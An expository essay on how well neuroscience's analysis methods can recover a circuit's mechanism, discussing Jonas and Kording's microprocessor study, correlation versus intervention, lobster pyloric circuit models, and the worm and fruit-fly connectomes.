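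They would start by buying a large supply of identical working radios and sorting the parts by colour and shape. Then they would remove parts one at a time to see which removals stopped the music. Someone finds a crucial wire that leads to a long extendable rod, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory shows that some radios play without the rod but need a graphite object instead. The two camps argue until a third researcher discovers a switch that determines which one a radio needs. An engineer would have recognised two aerials for different wavebands and the switch between them.

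The biologists' catalogue would help if one part had burnt out, because they could replace it. It would not help if several adjustable parts were out of tune, since tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix the radio in either case, mainly because engineers have a better language. His own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram. Such a diagram gives the type, value and connections of every part in a standard notation, so an engineer can spot an amplifier in a device they have never seen and calculate what it does. The biologists' diagrams of boxes and arrows rarely allow any calculation.

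This was satire and involved no experiment. Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009), in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, built a real device with a known mechanism: a Lego robot with two ultrasonic sensors, connected to a dish of living neurons from the cortex. The device stimulated the neurons at one of two sites, depending on whether an obstacle was on the left or right. A program then noted the order in which eight of the neurons fired their first spike (a brief electrical pulse), used that order to infer the obstacle's side, and steered the robot. The robot avoided obstacles throughout a 1,500-second run.

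Marom and colleagues imagined a physiologist who doesn't know the rule and suspects that the signal lies in the total number of spikes from moment to moment, regardless of which neurons fire them. They trained a standard classifier on these totals and tested it on data not used in training. It identified which side the obstacle was on about 90% of the time. The steering program never used the totals, but most physiologists would take this result as good evidence that they had found the neural code. The stimulus affects both the order of the spikes and their number, so either one reveals where the obstacle is.

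Swapping the order of the first spikes while keeping the totals the same could distinguish the two explanations, because the robot would then steer the wrong way. A reviewer suggested looking for experiments that rule out one explanation. Marom and colleagues agreed that this might work for their robot, which has a single design principle, but doubted that every product of evolution has one.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) moved the thought experiment to a desktop computer. One researcher measures voltages across the motherboard and finds that the disk controller is more active when the disk is in use. Others use a heat camera to map the regions that "light up" during word processing or games, then study correlations between the regions' activity. By comparing 25 normal computers with 25 that have a broken disk controller, they learn to diagnose the fault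 from the correlations. A physiologist pushes an electrode into the processor and finds a spot that responds to certain numbers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and notices that the ones with no picture have damage to the video card.

Everything Brown's fictional researchers find is true, and their diagnostic test is useful, but nobody could build a computer from the findings. Because the researchers are fictional, Brown could choose what they found. Jonas and Kording ran the analyses on a real design.

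### From a transistor to a video game

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502. This chip or a close variant ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Computer System, a games console. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that neuroscientists can't test their methods of analysis without the right data, and can't tell whether the data are right without methods they trust. He and Kording wanted to get around this problem by using a machine that people already understand.

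The chip's smallest parts are transistors, which work as switches. Each has three terminals, and a high voltage on one lets current flow between the other two. A NAND gate consists of two transistors in a row and a component that keeps the gate's output wire at a high voltage. The voltage drops only when both transistors are on and connect the wire to ground.

A byte is eight bits, so eight one-bit adders can add two bytes if each passes its carry to the next. These adders belong to the arithmetic logic unit, which also performs operations such as AND and OR. Nearby registers each hold a byte while the chip works on it. One of them, the accumulator, receives the results of arithmetic.

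The chip runs a program by repeating a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, a decoder turns it into signals that activate the right blocks, and those blocks carry out the instruction. For example, the byte 105 is an instruction to add the next byte in memory to the accumulator, along with any carry from an earlier operation. If the accumulator holds 7, the next byte is 5 and there is no carry, the result is 12. A game consists of thousands of such instructions stored on a cartridge, and the chip uses the same cycle to run every game.

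Computer science students learn this account, which is far shorter than a list of transistors and lets them predict what the chip will do, repair it and redesign it. Jonas and Kording didn't expect a single analysis to produce the whole account, but they hoped the methods would at least point towards it.

The wiring diagram came from the Visual6502 project. Its members dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon under a microscope in 72 tiles. Using software and manual tracing, they found 3,510 transistors that act as switches. From the layout, they inferred another 1,018 that only hold wires at a high voltage. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of the kind neuroscientists would like for a brain.

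With this diagram, programmers could simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording's version simulated 1,000 clock cycles a second, roughly a thousandth the speed of the real chip. They ran ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as an animal's behaviours. Unlike neuroscientists studying brains, they had noise-free recordings of every part and could repeat any experiment exactly.

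### Wiring and lesions

Jonas and Kording had already published a statistical method that sorts neurons into types by which other neurons they connect to and how far away those neurons are. They applied it to the part of the chip around three of the registers. One group consisted of clocked transistors, which hold stored bits. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Transistors in another group controlled whether the registers read data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

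This is one of the paper's more successful results, because the groups correspond to real roles in the circuit. But the chip has only one physical type of switching transistor, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the groups are physically different parts. The analysis also doesn't name the groups. Jonas and Kording could call one "clocked" because they already knew that the chip has a clock and what it does. They add that the connectome was essential because the simulator depends on it, though simulating the chip does not explain it.

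They then tried lesions, disabling a part to see which behaviour fails. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and started each game. If the chip failed to draw the first frame, they counted that game as failed.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so there must be a small error, but it doesn't affect the argument.

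In the table, 186 transistors are each needed by only one of the three games. No part of the chip is specific to a game, so it would be wrong to call some of these *Donkey Kong* transistors, as a neuroscientist with similar results from an animal might. Each transistor helps to carry out some small general operation, and a game fails without it if the game needs that operation before the first frame. Suppose that, of the three games, only *Pitfall* subtracts while it is starting up. A fault in a wire that serves only subtraction would stop *Pitfall* and leave the other two running, but it would also stop any other program that subtracts.

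The 1,565 harmless transistors are equally easy to misread. They make up nearly half of those on the chip, but the experiment shows only that these games can reach their first frame with any one of them stuck on. A transistor would count as harmless if it mattered only when the player jumps, or if it caused trouble when stuck off but not when stuck on.

### Recording the transistors

Much of neuroscience consists of recording neurons while an animal sees or does something. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on.

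Jonas and Kording began with tuning curves, which plot a unit's activity against some property of the input or output. They chose the brightness of the pixel that the console had most recently drawn, and measured each transistor's activity over the 100 time steps before it. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single peak at a preferred brightness, like many neurons in textbooks, and others had more complicated curves. They show five of these transistors, and know from the chip's design that none has a direct role in setting the brightness. Activity and brightness probably change together because the game goes through stages that differ both in what the chip is doing and in how bright the picture is. A neuron's tuning curve can mislead in the same way, whether the neuron comes before the relevant computation, after it or alongside it.

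Jonas and Kording next recorded which of 64 transistors were spiking at each moment, a pattern that neuroscientists call a spike word. The group as a whole was strongly coordinated, even though almost every pair of transistors was close to uncorrelated. When Jonas and Kording shuffled the data in a way that would make no difference if the transistors acted independently, the number of spikes per word changed a great deal.

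A half adder shows how this can happen. If its two inputs are random, knowing either one alone doesn't help predict the sum bit, but the two together determine it exactly. Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs of real neurons and strong coordination overall, and they often hope to learn from these patterns how the neurons interact. The chip produces much the same statistics from very simple interactions between its parts, so the pattern is weak evidence of what kind of system produced it.

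Jonas and Kording also imitated recordings that combine the activity of many neurons, such as local field potentials from electrodes and brain scans that measure blood flow. They added up the transistor switching in an area about half a millimetre across and smoothed it over time. The results looked surprisingly like brain recordings. Different regions had different rhythms, and the strength of the signal fell with frequency roughly as a power law, which some neuroscientists take as a sign that the brain is at a critical point between order and disorder.

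The chip's rhythms are a by-product of its computation and reveal little about how information moves through it. Researchers often treat the mix of frequencies in a brain signal as a clue to the underlying biology, which includes many kinds of cells and chemical messengers. The chip produces a similarly rich mix with only one kind of switch.

### Predicting one region from another

Rhythms don't show which region influences which. For that, neuroscientists often use Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, who introduced it in 1969. It tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. To find out whether region X influences region Y, the analyst fits two equations to the recordings. The first predicts Y at time t from its own last p values:

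y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + … + aₚ·y(t−p) + error₁

The second also uses the last p values of X:

y(t) = c₁·y(t−1) + … + cₚ·y(t−p) + b₁·x(t−1) + … + bₚ·x(t−p) + error₂

The strength of the influence is then

ln(variance of error₁ / variance of error₂)

If adding X doesn't improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and the strength is zero. If adding X halves the variance, the strength is ln 2, or about 0.69. Jonas and Kording used conditional Granger causality, which includes the past of the other recorded regions in both equations. This prevents the method from attributing to X an influence that passes through one of those regions. They set p to 20 and applied the method to five regions: two parts of the decoder, the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero), the registers and the accumulator.

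The method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator. In *Donkey Kong*, however, it indicated that the two parts of the decoder communicate, although they work independently. In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

These errors are unsurprising because a signal can help predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) lists other sources of false results, including unrecorded common causes, indirect routes, noise and differences in sampling rate. All regions of a microprocessor share a common cause, because one clock sets their pace.

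The test also favored the method, because Jonas and Kording placed all five recording sites inside blocks whose functions they knew. An investigator without that knowledge might record from sites that each straddle two blocks, and a correct arrow between two such sites would be hard to interpret.

### Six patterns for 3,510 transistors

The last method used every transistor at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for a few patterns of activity that, added together in varying amounts, come close to reproducing the whole recording. If V is a table with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step, the method looks for two smaller tables W and H, with no negative numbers, such that

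V ≈ W × H

W gives the weight of each transistor in each pattern, and H gives the strength of each pattern at each moment. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because that number made the results easiest to interpret.

To find out what the patterns meant, the researchers compared them with 25 known signals in the chip. Two patterns closely followed the two phases of the clock, and one followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. Neuroscientists who find a match like this in a brain usually conclude that the brain represents the matched variable. The matches in the chip are real, but they reflect its timing and memory access and don't reveal its registers, adders or instructions. The comparison also required a list of the right signals, which nobody has for a brain.

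The recording of *Space Invaders* covers 3,510 transistors over 100,000 time steps, or 351 million entries. The six patterns take up 621,060 numbers, about 565 times fewer, mostly because the chip's activity is repetitive. Someone who had only the six patterns could not predict what the chip would do with a different game.

### Was it a fair test?

Krauss and Schilling (2020), in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions*, describe the results as a shock to the research community. Whether the shock was warranted depends on how closely the test resembles what neuroscientists do.

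Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive. They applied each one mostly separately, whereas a good laboratory would use the result of one experiment to design the next. They defend this choice by saying that graduate students learn these methods, and that newer ones may add something. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. The evidence supports a narrower claim about current approaches, because no team of neuroscientists who didn't know the chip's design tried to combine the methods and failed.

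The paper also had no way to score success. The investigators knew the textbook account and judged that the results fell well short of it. Few readers would disagree, but a formal criterion would let people compare methods that fall short by different amounts. Gurushankar and Grover wrote their definition of reverse engineering partly in response to this gap.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated chip did very little. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and the team had not reconstructed the joystick hardware. The factorisation covers only the start-up of each game, and Jonas and Kording accept that many aspects of the computation would therefore not appear in it. It would be unfair to expect a method to find an idle circuit. They point out, though, that animal experiments also use a narrow range of tasks. Much research on movement, for example, studies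 reaching.

Another objection is that the instructions for *Donkey Kong* are on the cartridge, so no study of the processor alone could explain why the ape throws barrels. This undermines the comparison between games and behaviours, since an animal's behaviour depends heavily on how its own brain is wired. Brette, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, goes further and disputes that brains are programmable at all.

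Jonas and Kording can partly answer this objection. They wanted to know how the processor computes, not to explain the games, and they judged the methods against the textbook account of registers, an arithmetic unit and an instruction cycle, all of which are on the chip or visible in its activity. The objection doesn't excuse the methods' failure on that question, but it does weaken the lesion result as a warning about brains. A transistor specific to *Donkey Kong* is absurd because the chip is general-purpose, but the idea that some neurons serve a single behaviour is less obviously absurd.

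The broadest objection is that brains are very different from chips. Neurons are analogue and slow, work in parallel on a huge scale and have thousands of inputs, and evolution produced them rather than a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be cautious about generalising, but they argue that most of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has one type of switch instead of hundreds of types of neuron, behaves identically every time, and is far smaller. If a method fails on the chip, its users need a reason to expect it to work on the brain.

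Some methods may work better on brains than on chips. Brains are less brittle, so damage to them can have graded effects, which are more informative than a crash. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster contrasts the chip, which either runs a game or crashes, with young zebrafish, whose swimming changed in subtle and sometimes unexpected ways after researchers destroyed small groups of neurons. Brains may also have regions that are more specialised than those of the 6502, which would make tuning curves more informative, although Jonas and Kording suspect that part of this apparent specialisation is an illusion. These arguments don't show that the methods do work better on brains, and we don't understand any brain well enough to check their results.

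### What would have worked better

Seol argues from the study that if people can't interpret a chip despite complete knowledge of its 3,510 transistors, nobody will have more luck with the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. But people can interpret the 6502, and students do so every year. Jonas and Kording showed that certain methods fail when they don't use engineers' concepts, and they suggested several improvements.

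Jonas and Kording could have made the lesion results easier to interpret by running simpler programs. A whole game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so almost any fault has a chance of stopping it. If the chip did the same arithmetic operation at every step, a lesion that spoiled the answer would point much more directly to the parts that do arithmetic. They could then have compared the results with those from a program that only copies bytes between registers. They chose not to write such programs because neuroscientists can't make an animal perform one elementary computation and nothing else.

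They thought the most obvious help would come from a better theory. Someone who suspects that the chip contains adders can look for them. A one-bit adder has three inputs and two outputs, so its truth table has eight rows, and there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible tables. A small piece of circuit that matches the adder in every row is unlikely to do so by accident. Designers often save a gate by passing on the opposite of a carry, which complicates the search, but the investigator can check for that too.

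Benster proposes building up to this from single transistors. An experimenter would set the voltages on one transistor and record the output, then do the same with a few transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with larger circuits such as the adder. With the wiring diagram, this could lead to the engineers' own account of the chip. Such tests are easy to run in the simulator, since even an eight-bit adder with a carry has only 2¹⁷ (131,072) combinations of inputs. The difficulty is deciding which transistors belong together, because most groups of a hundred transistors don't compute anything with a name. In a chip, this grouping is part of the design. Benster adds that nobody knows what the corresponding modules of the brain are, or whether the brain can be summarised as a hierarchy of modules.

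*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* takes up Jonas and Kording's challenge with a real circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons, which tracks the direction a fruit fly's head is facing. The paper works out the circuit's effective layout, then uses a computer to find connection strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, a ring of neurons in which a single patch of activity marks the heading. Having a theory in advance made the problem manageable. But because the computer chose the strengths to fit the theory, the result shows only that the circuit could work this way.

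Jonas and Kording also suggested developing better methods of analysis and testing them on the chip. Wang and Kording (2022) followed this up in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They returned to the problem of finding which transistors affect which others, on which Granger causality had done so poorly, and began by establishing the true effects. They ran the simulator on *Donkey Kong*, changed the state of one transistor, and compared every other transistor with an undisturbed run over the next half-cycle of the clock. They recorded an effect if there was any difference. They kept the comparison this short because a disturbance can eventually spread to parts that have no direct link to its source. They repeated the procedure for every transistor with a distinct pattern of activity, at many points in the game.

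In the first stretch of the game, there were real effects in only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs of transistors, so a method that always answered "no effect" would be useless despite being right more than 99% of the time.

Wang and Kording then trained a neural network on pairs of recordings labelled with the true answer. They used half of the chip's transistors for training and tested the network on the other half, where it was given only ordinary, undisturbed activity. It did significantly better than Granger causality and two other standard methods. On simulated brain scans and data about genes, it also did better than methods designed by people.

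This is good evidence that neuroscientists could improve on Granger causality if they had enough examples with known answers. To get those examples, they would have to disturb real neurons one at a time or trust that a simulation resembles the brain. The trained network is also harder to understand than the two equations it replaces, and Wang and Kording had to use a separate technique to see which parts of the recordings it relied on. Even if it never made a mistake, its output for the 6502 would be a list of which transistors affect which others, which is roughly the wiring diagram Jonas and Kording started with, with arrows added.

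## Evidence from brains: correlations, interventions and wiring diagrams

Jonas and Kording could check their results against the textbook account of the microprocessor, but neuroscientists have no such account of a brain. They have recordings of activity, experiments in which they disturb one cell and record the others, and, for a few small animals, complete wiring diagrams. The half adder, whose mechanism nobody disputes, shows how little a recording of a circuit's activity can reveal about how the circuit works.

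### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose an investigator records a half adder's wires while the inputs x and y vary at random, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The correlation between two wires is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For x and the sum bit, the covariance is

P(x = 1 and sum = 1) − P(x = 1) × P(sum = 1) = 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 0

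The same is true of y, although the two inputs together determine the sum. The two outputs are never 1 at the same time, so their covariance is

0 − 1/2 × 1/4 = −1/8

The sum and carry outputs have standard deviations of 1/2 and √3/4, and their correlation is −1/√3, or about −0.58. Yet in a chip with one XOR gate and one AND gate, neither output affects the other. The carry's correlation with each input is equally strong, at +0.58, and each input does affect the carry. An investigator who took every strong correlation for a connection would find two of the four true connections, miss the two from the inputs to the sum, and add a false one between the sum and the carry.

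The numbers also depend on the inputs the investigator uses, even though the chip stays the same. If each input is 1 nine times out of ten, the correlation between x and the sum becomes −0.62, because y is usually 1, and when it is, switching x on switches the sum off. If each input is 1 only one time in ten, the correlation is +0.62.

In a half adder that computes the carry first, the carry does affect the sum, but the correlation between them is still −0.58. The two designs produce identical recordings on these four wires, but an intervention can distinguish them. If the investigator sets both inputs to 1 and forces the carry wire to 0, the sum stays at 0 in the chip with separate XOR and AND gates but changes to 1 in the carry-first chip.

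### What makes an account a mechanism

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test of whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour. Interfering with the part must change the behaviour, and prompting the behaviour must change what the part does. In 2011 he and David Kaplan, another philosopher, proposed that a model explains a behaviour only if its variables correspond to the parts of the real mechanism, their activities or their organisation, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. The model may still leave out a great deal of detail.

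The formula sum = x + y − 2xy fails this criterion. It gives the right sum bit for every input, but no part of the chip doubles a number or subtracts one from another, so nobody could use the formula to repair the chip. Mazviita Chirimuuta, also a philosopher, objects that the criterion is too narrow. She argues that some models in neuroscience explain why a certain way of coding information is efficient, whichever cells carry it out. Such explanations are at Marr's computational level and don't require a map of the parts.

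John Krakauer and colleagues defended the importance of this level in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017). Researchers can now switch chosen neurons on or off with light and report that these neurons are necessary and sufficient for some behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues accept that such experiments establish causes, but deny that this amounts to understanding, because it leaves open what the neurons compute and how. They argue that careful study of behaviour should come first, since it shows what problem the animal is solving and narrows down the procedures it might be using.

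Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey grasps an object and when it watches someone else do so. Many researchers concluded that these cells let monkeys understand other people's actions, but the recordings could not show whether monkeys have that ability. The lesion experiments on the microprocessor went wrong in a similar way, since none of the chip's parts has the function of playing *Donkey Kong*.

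Discoveries sometimes run in the other direction, from neurons to behavior. John O'Keefe found place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot, by recording neurons in moving animals, and his finding prompted much new work on how rats navigate. So the order that Krakauer and colleagues recommend is not the only fruitful one, but their claim that a list of causes is not yet an explanation doesn't depend on that order.

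### Wiring inferred from activity

Tracing the connections between neurons under a microscope is slow and expensive, so researchers often try to infer them from recordings. Correlation is a poor guide, because if neuron A drives both B and C, then B and C will fire together even if they aren't connected. Statistical methods try to "explain away" such correlations by accounting for A and checking whether any correlation between B and C remains.

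This works only if the method assumes the right relationship between A and the others. Suppose that B and C each respond to the square of A's signal, plus some noise, and that A's signal is symmetric around zero. An analyst who assumes a straight-line relationship will find that A explains none of the correlation between B and C, so the two will appear to be directly connected. Recording for longer won't correct the mistake and will make the analyst more confident in it.

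Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that even sophisticated methods for inferring wiring from activity, given unlimited data from every cell in a circuit, tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. This happens when the model used for inference doesn't match the circuit's real dynamics, a mismatch they consider inevitable with real brains.

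Das and Fiete used simulated circuits, so they knew the true wiring. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes a ring of neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to the others. They then strengthened all the connections together without changing the layout. With weak connections, the circuit resembled a sensory area that mostly follows its input. With strong ones, it resembled a memory circuit, which generates patterns of its own. The activity of distant neurons then rose and fell together, and a wide range of methods for inferring connectivity made the same kind of error.

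Das and Fiete suggest suppressing the circuit with a simple input and recording it while it is far from its usual balance. With enough of this data, they expect even plain correlations to estimate connectivity better than sophisticated methods do from ordinary recordings. This mild intervention doesn't require control over single cells.

*Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning and functional coupling* addresses a related problem: most of the neurons driving any recorded cell go unrecorded. It reports that common procedures give biased estimates when the model has several equally good solutions. This bias is much harder to notice than widely varying estimates would be.

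### One rhythm from many circuits

Even a correct wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how each neuron behaves. The standard example is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Some of its cells produce the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker group, a neuron called LP and a group called PY fire bursts of spikes in that order. Researchers have worked out which of these cells connect to which.

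In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely the remaining properties have to be set. Their model had three neurons, one for each group, and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell, which made 135,000 combinations. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with realistic behaviour of its own, for 150 combinations of neurons. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

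About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order with the right overlaps. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if it was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on each of 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. Of the total, 452,516 circuits (2.2%) passed. These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and nearly every synapse took values across its whole range.

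They narrowed the target further by picking three successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looking for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches. Most of the synapses in these groups still varied over the full range.

The successful circuits did share some features. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, a low value on the scale used, in only 0.1% of them, and it is also weak in real animals. The pacemaker largely set the tempo. Some circuits failed because PY fired before LP. These had a strong slow synapse onto LP and a strong fast one onto PY, so PY recovered from inhibition first. These facts are short and let us predict what will happen if somebody changes a part, so they count as understanding by the standard used here. A list of exact strengths for one lobster would be longer and would not apply to other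 lobsters.

The study also shows why averaging can mislead. If a circuit works only when the product of two conductances is 16, one healthy animal might have 2 and 8 and another 8 and 2. Averaging across the two animals gives 5 and 5, whose product is 25, so the averaged circuit would not work in any animal. Averaging over animals is a standard way of removing noise, but Prinz and colleagues warn that it treats real differences between individuals as measurement errors.

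The models don't show whether real animals differ as much as the models do. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same identified neuron had conductances that differed severalfold between animals. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned the conclusion based on their own experiments and models. They also questioned whether a database of simulations is a suitable way to answer such a question. A model circuit only has to produce one rhythm under one set of conditions, whereas a lobster has to keep digesting under the influence of many chemical signals. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this demand might rule out many of their solutions.

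Later work has used such demands to distinguish circuits that look the same. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many different circuits must produce the same output, but disturbing them can expose their differences. For example, injecting current into one neuron can shift the timing of the others by an amount that depends on the connections. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested how much 100 different models with similar rhythms could be changed before they lost those rhythms. The models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves, which suggests that investigators should measure the neurons' own properties most carefully.

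### The worm with a known wiring diagram

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about a decade of tracing neurons through printed electron microscope images with felt-tip pens. The diagram lacked some connections in the nerve cord, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* reports that earlier attempts to complete it relied on an unjustified assumption that a few neurons were representative of others. Still, for decades no other animal's nervous system was mapped as completely.

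A map of this kind shows where neurons touch, but often not whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how fast it works. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these things directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and contain a protein that glows when the neuron is active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron, usually chosen at random, every 30 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

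A functional connection here means that activating one neuron reliably changes another, by any route through the network. Their statistical test for such a connection was strict, and 1,310 pairs (6%) passed. About 11% of these connections were inhibitory. Many of the other pairs failed because the evidence was too weak. Directly wired pairs were more likely to pass, but a large fraction of them met a separate strict test for having no functional connection.

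To compare these results with the wiring diagram, Randi and colleagues simulated how signals would travel along every path in it. They used synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess whether it excites or inhibits, then activated each simulated neuron. Pairs of neurons with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger measured response, but overall the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. Letting a computer choose the best strengths and signs, using only connections in the diagram, improved the fit but left it poor.

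Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without wires. They release small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their signalling was closer to what the wiring predicts. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it in normal worms caused strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring predicted would not respond. In the mutants these responses were weak or absent. The receiving neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID produces, which is independent evidence that RID signals to them through neuropeptides.

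The search found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only through peptides, and some of the signals arrived in less than a second. Peptides were known for slowly adjusting how excitable neurons are, but in the worm they can also carry fast signals, as ordinary synapses do.

Randi and colleagues then tried to predict which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm. Raw synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the simulation built from the wiring did somewhat better. The best predictions came from the measured responses, which amount to a large table of what happens when each neuron is activated. The method that predicted best therefore offers the least explanation. The surprising finding that peptides carry fast signals between unconnected cells came from the disagreement between the table and the wiring diagram.

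The size of that disagreement is uncertain. The worms could hardly move during the experiment, and their genetic changes had made them sluggish even when free. The simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties might be wrong. Peptide signals may also matter less in large animals, because molecules take longer to drift across a bigger brain. These caveats don't explain RID's effects on its targets, which would be hard to account for by the wiring even without a simulation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which uses a newer simulation based on the wiring, also groups the worm's neurons into communities that differ meaningfully from those found in Randi and colleagues' measurements.

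### A fly's brain in simulation

In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain. The fly's nervous system has 400 times as many neurons and 7,000 times as many synapses as the worm's, according to *Connectomes*, a review of the field by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026). Software now does much of the tracing that White's team did by hand.

The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a working simulation of more than 125,000 neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Synapse counts set the strength of the connections, and predicted neurotransmitters determined which were inhibitory. The only adjustable number was the effect of a single synapse. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that experiments had linked to feeding. They also confirmed new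 predictions by activating neurons in living flies. Stimulating the model's antennae activated a small set of grooming neurons that did not overlap with the taste circuits, the kind of separation Herbert Simon expected in complex systems.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects movement. It is built from hundreds of nearly identical columns, each handling a small patch of the visual field. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring diagram, together with the assumption that neurons of the same type are alike, reduced what they had to estimate from well over a million connection strengths to 734 numbers. These describe how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse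 between each pair of types.

They set these numbers by using gradient descent to train the model to work out how each part of a scene was moving in short video clips. They then compared the model's neurons with those in real flies, as 26 earlier studies had described them. This is a fair test because the training used no recordings of neurons.

They trained 50 versions and concentrated on the ten that did best at the task. Many neurons in the visual system respond either to light getting brighter or to light getting darker, and experiments had established which for 32 of the cell types in the model. The models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 neurons as the fly's motion detectors, each with four subtypes tuned to different directions. The models made some errors. For example, the best ones predicted the wrong response to a flash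 for one cell type, Tm4.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed various pieces of information to find out which ones mattered:

| What the model had | Brighter or darker? | Sensitive to direction? | Which direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training on the task | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, random values instead of training | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Training, but no synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
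| Training, but only which types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The second row helps explain how Shiu's simulation could succeed without any training. Whether a taste signal reaches the feeding neurons depends mainly on which cells connect to which and whether they excite or inhibit. But detecting motion depends on timing, which the wiring diagram doesn't record. To work out the timing, Lappalainen and colleagues had to know what the circuit is for, which decades of research on fly vision had established. This is quantitative support for Krakauer and colleagues' argument.

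The trained models also contain a mechanism that a person can follow. A T4 cell that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch and slower inhibition from the area just above. Suppose a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to move between these two areas, and the inhibition is delayed by 50 milliseconds. An edge moving down reaches the upper area first, and the inhibition from there arrives just as the edge excites the centre, cancelling the excitation. An edge moving up excites the centre first, and the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds later, too late to stop the response. The real times differ, but the principle is the same. Physiologists had already found the fast excitation and delayed inhibition in living flies. The models also made a new prediction, that neighbouring T4 cells with the same preference strengthen one another's responses when the whole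 scene moves together.

This account meets Kaplan and Craver's criterion better than most brain models, because each variable stands for an identifiable cell or synapse. Only interventions on living flies can confirm that each dependency is causal, and this study has not yet confirmed the support between neighbouring T4 cells in this way.

### How much a connectome settles

The 50 models shared a wiring diagram and a task, but they did not all agree. Their predictions for the upward-preferring T4 cells fell into three clusters. The cells correctly preferred upward motion in the first cluster, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The first two differ by less than half a per cent, so task error alone hardly distinguishes the correct preference from its opposite.

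In one of the two clusters with a preference, the first of two types of inhibitory cell that feed T4 responds to brightening and the second to darkening. In the other cluster, these roles are swapped. One measurement of T4 in a living fly is therefore enough to rule out the wrong cluster and determine how both inhibitory cell types respond.

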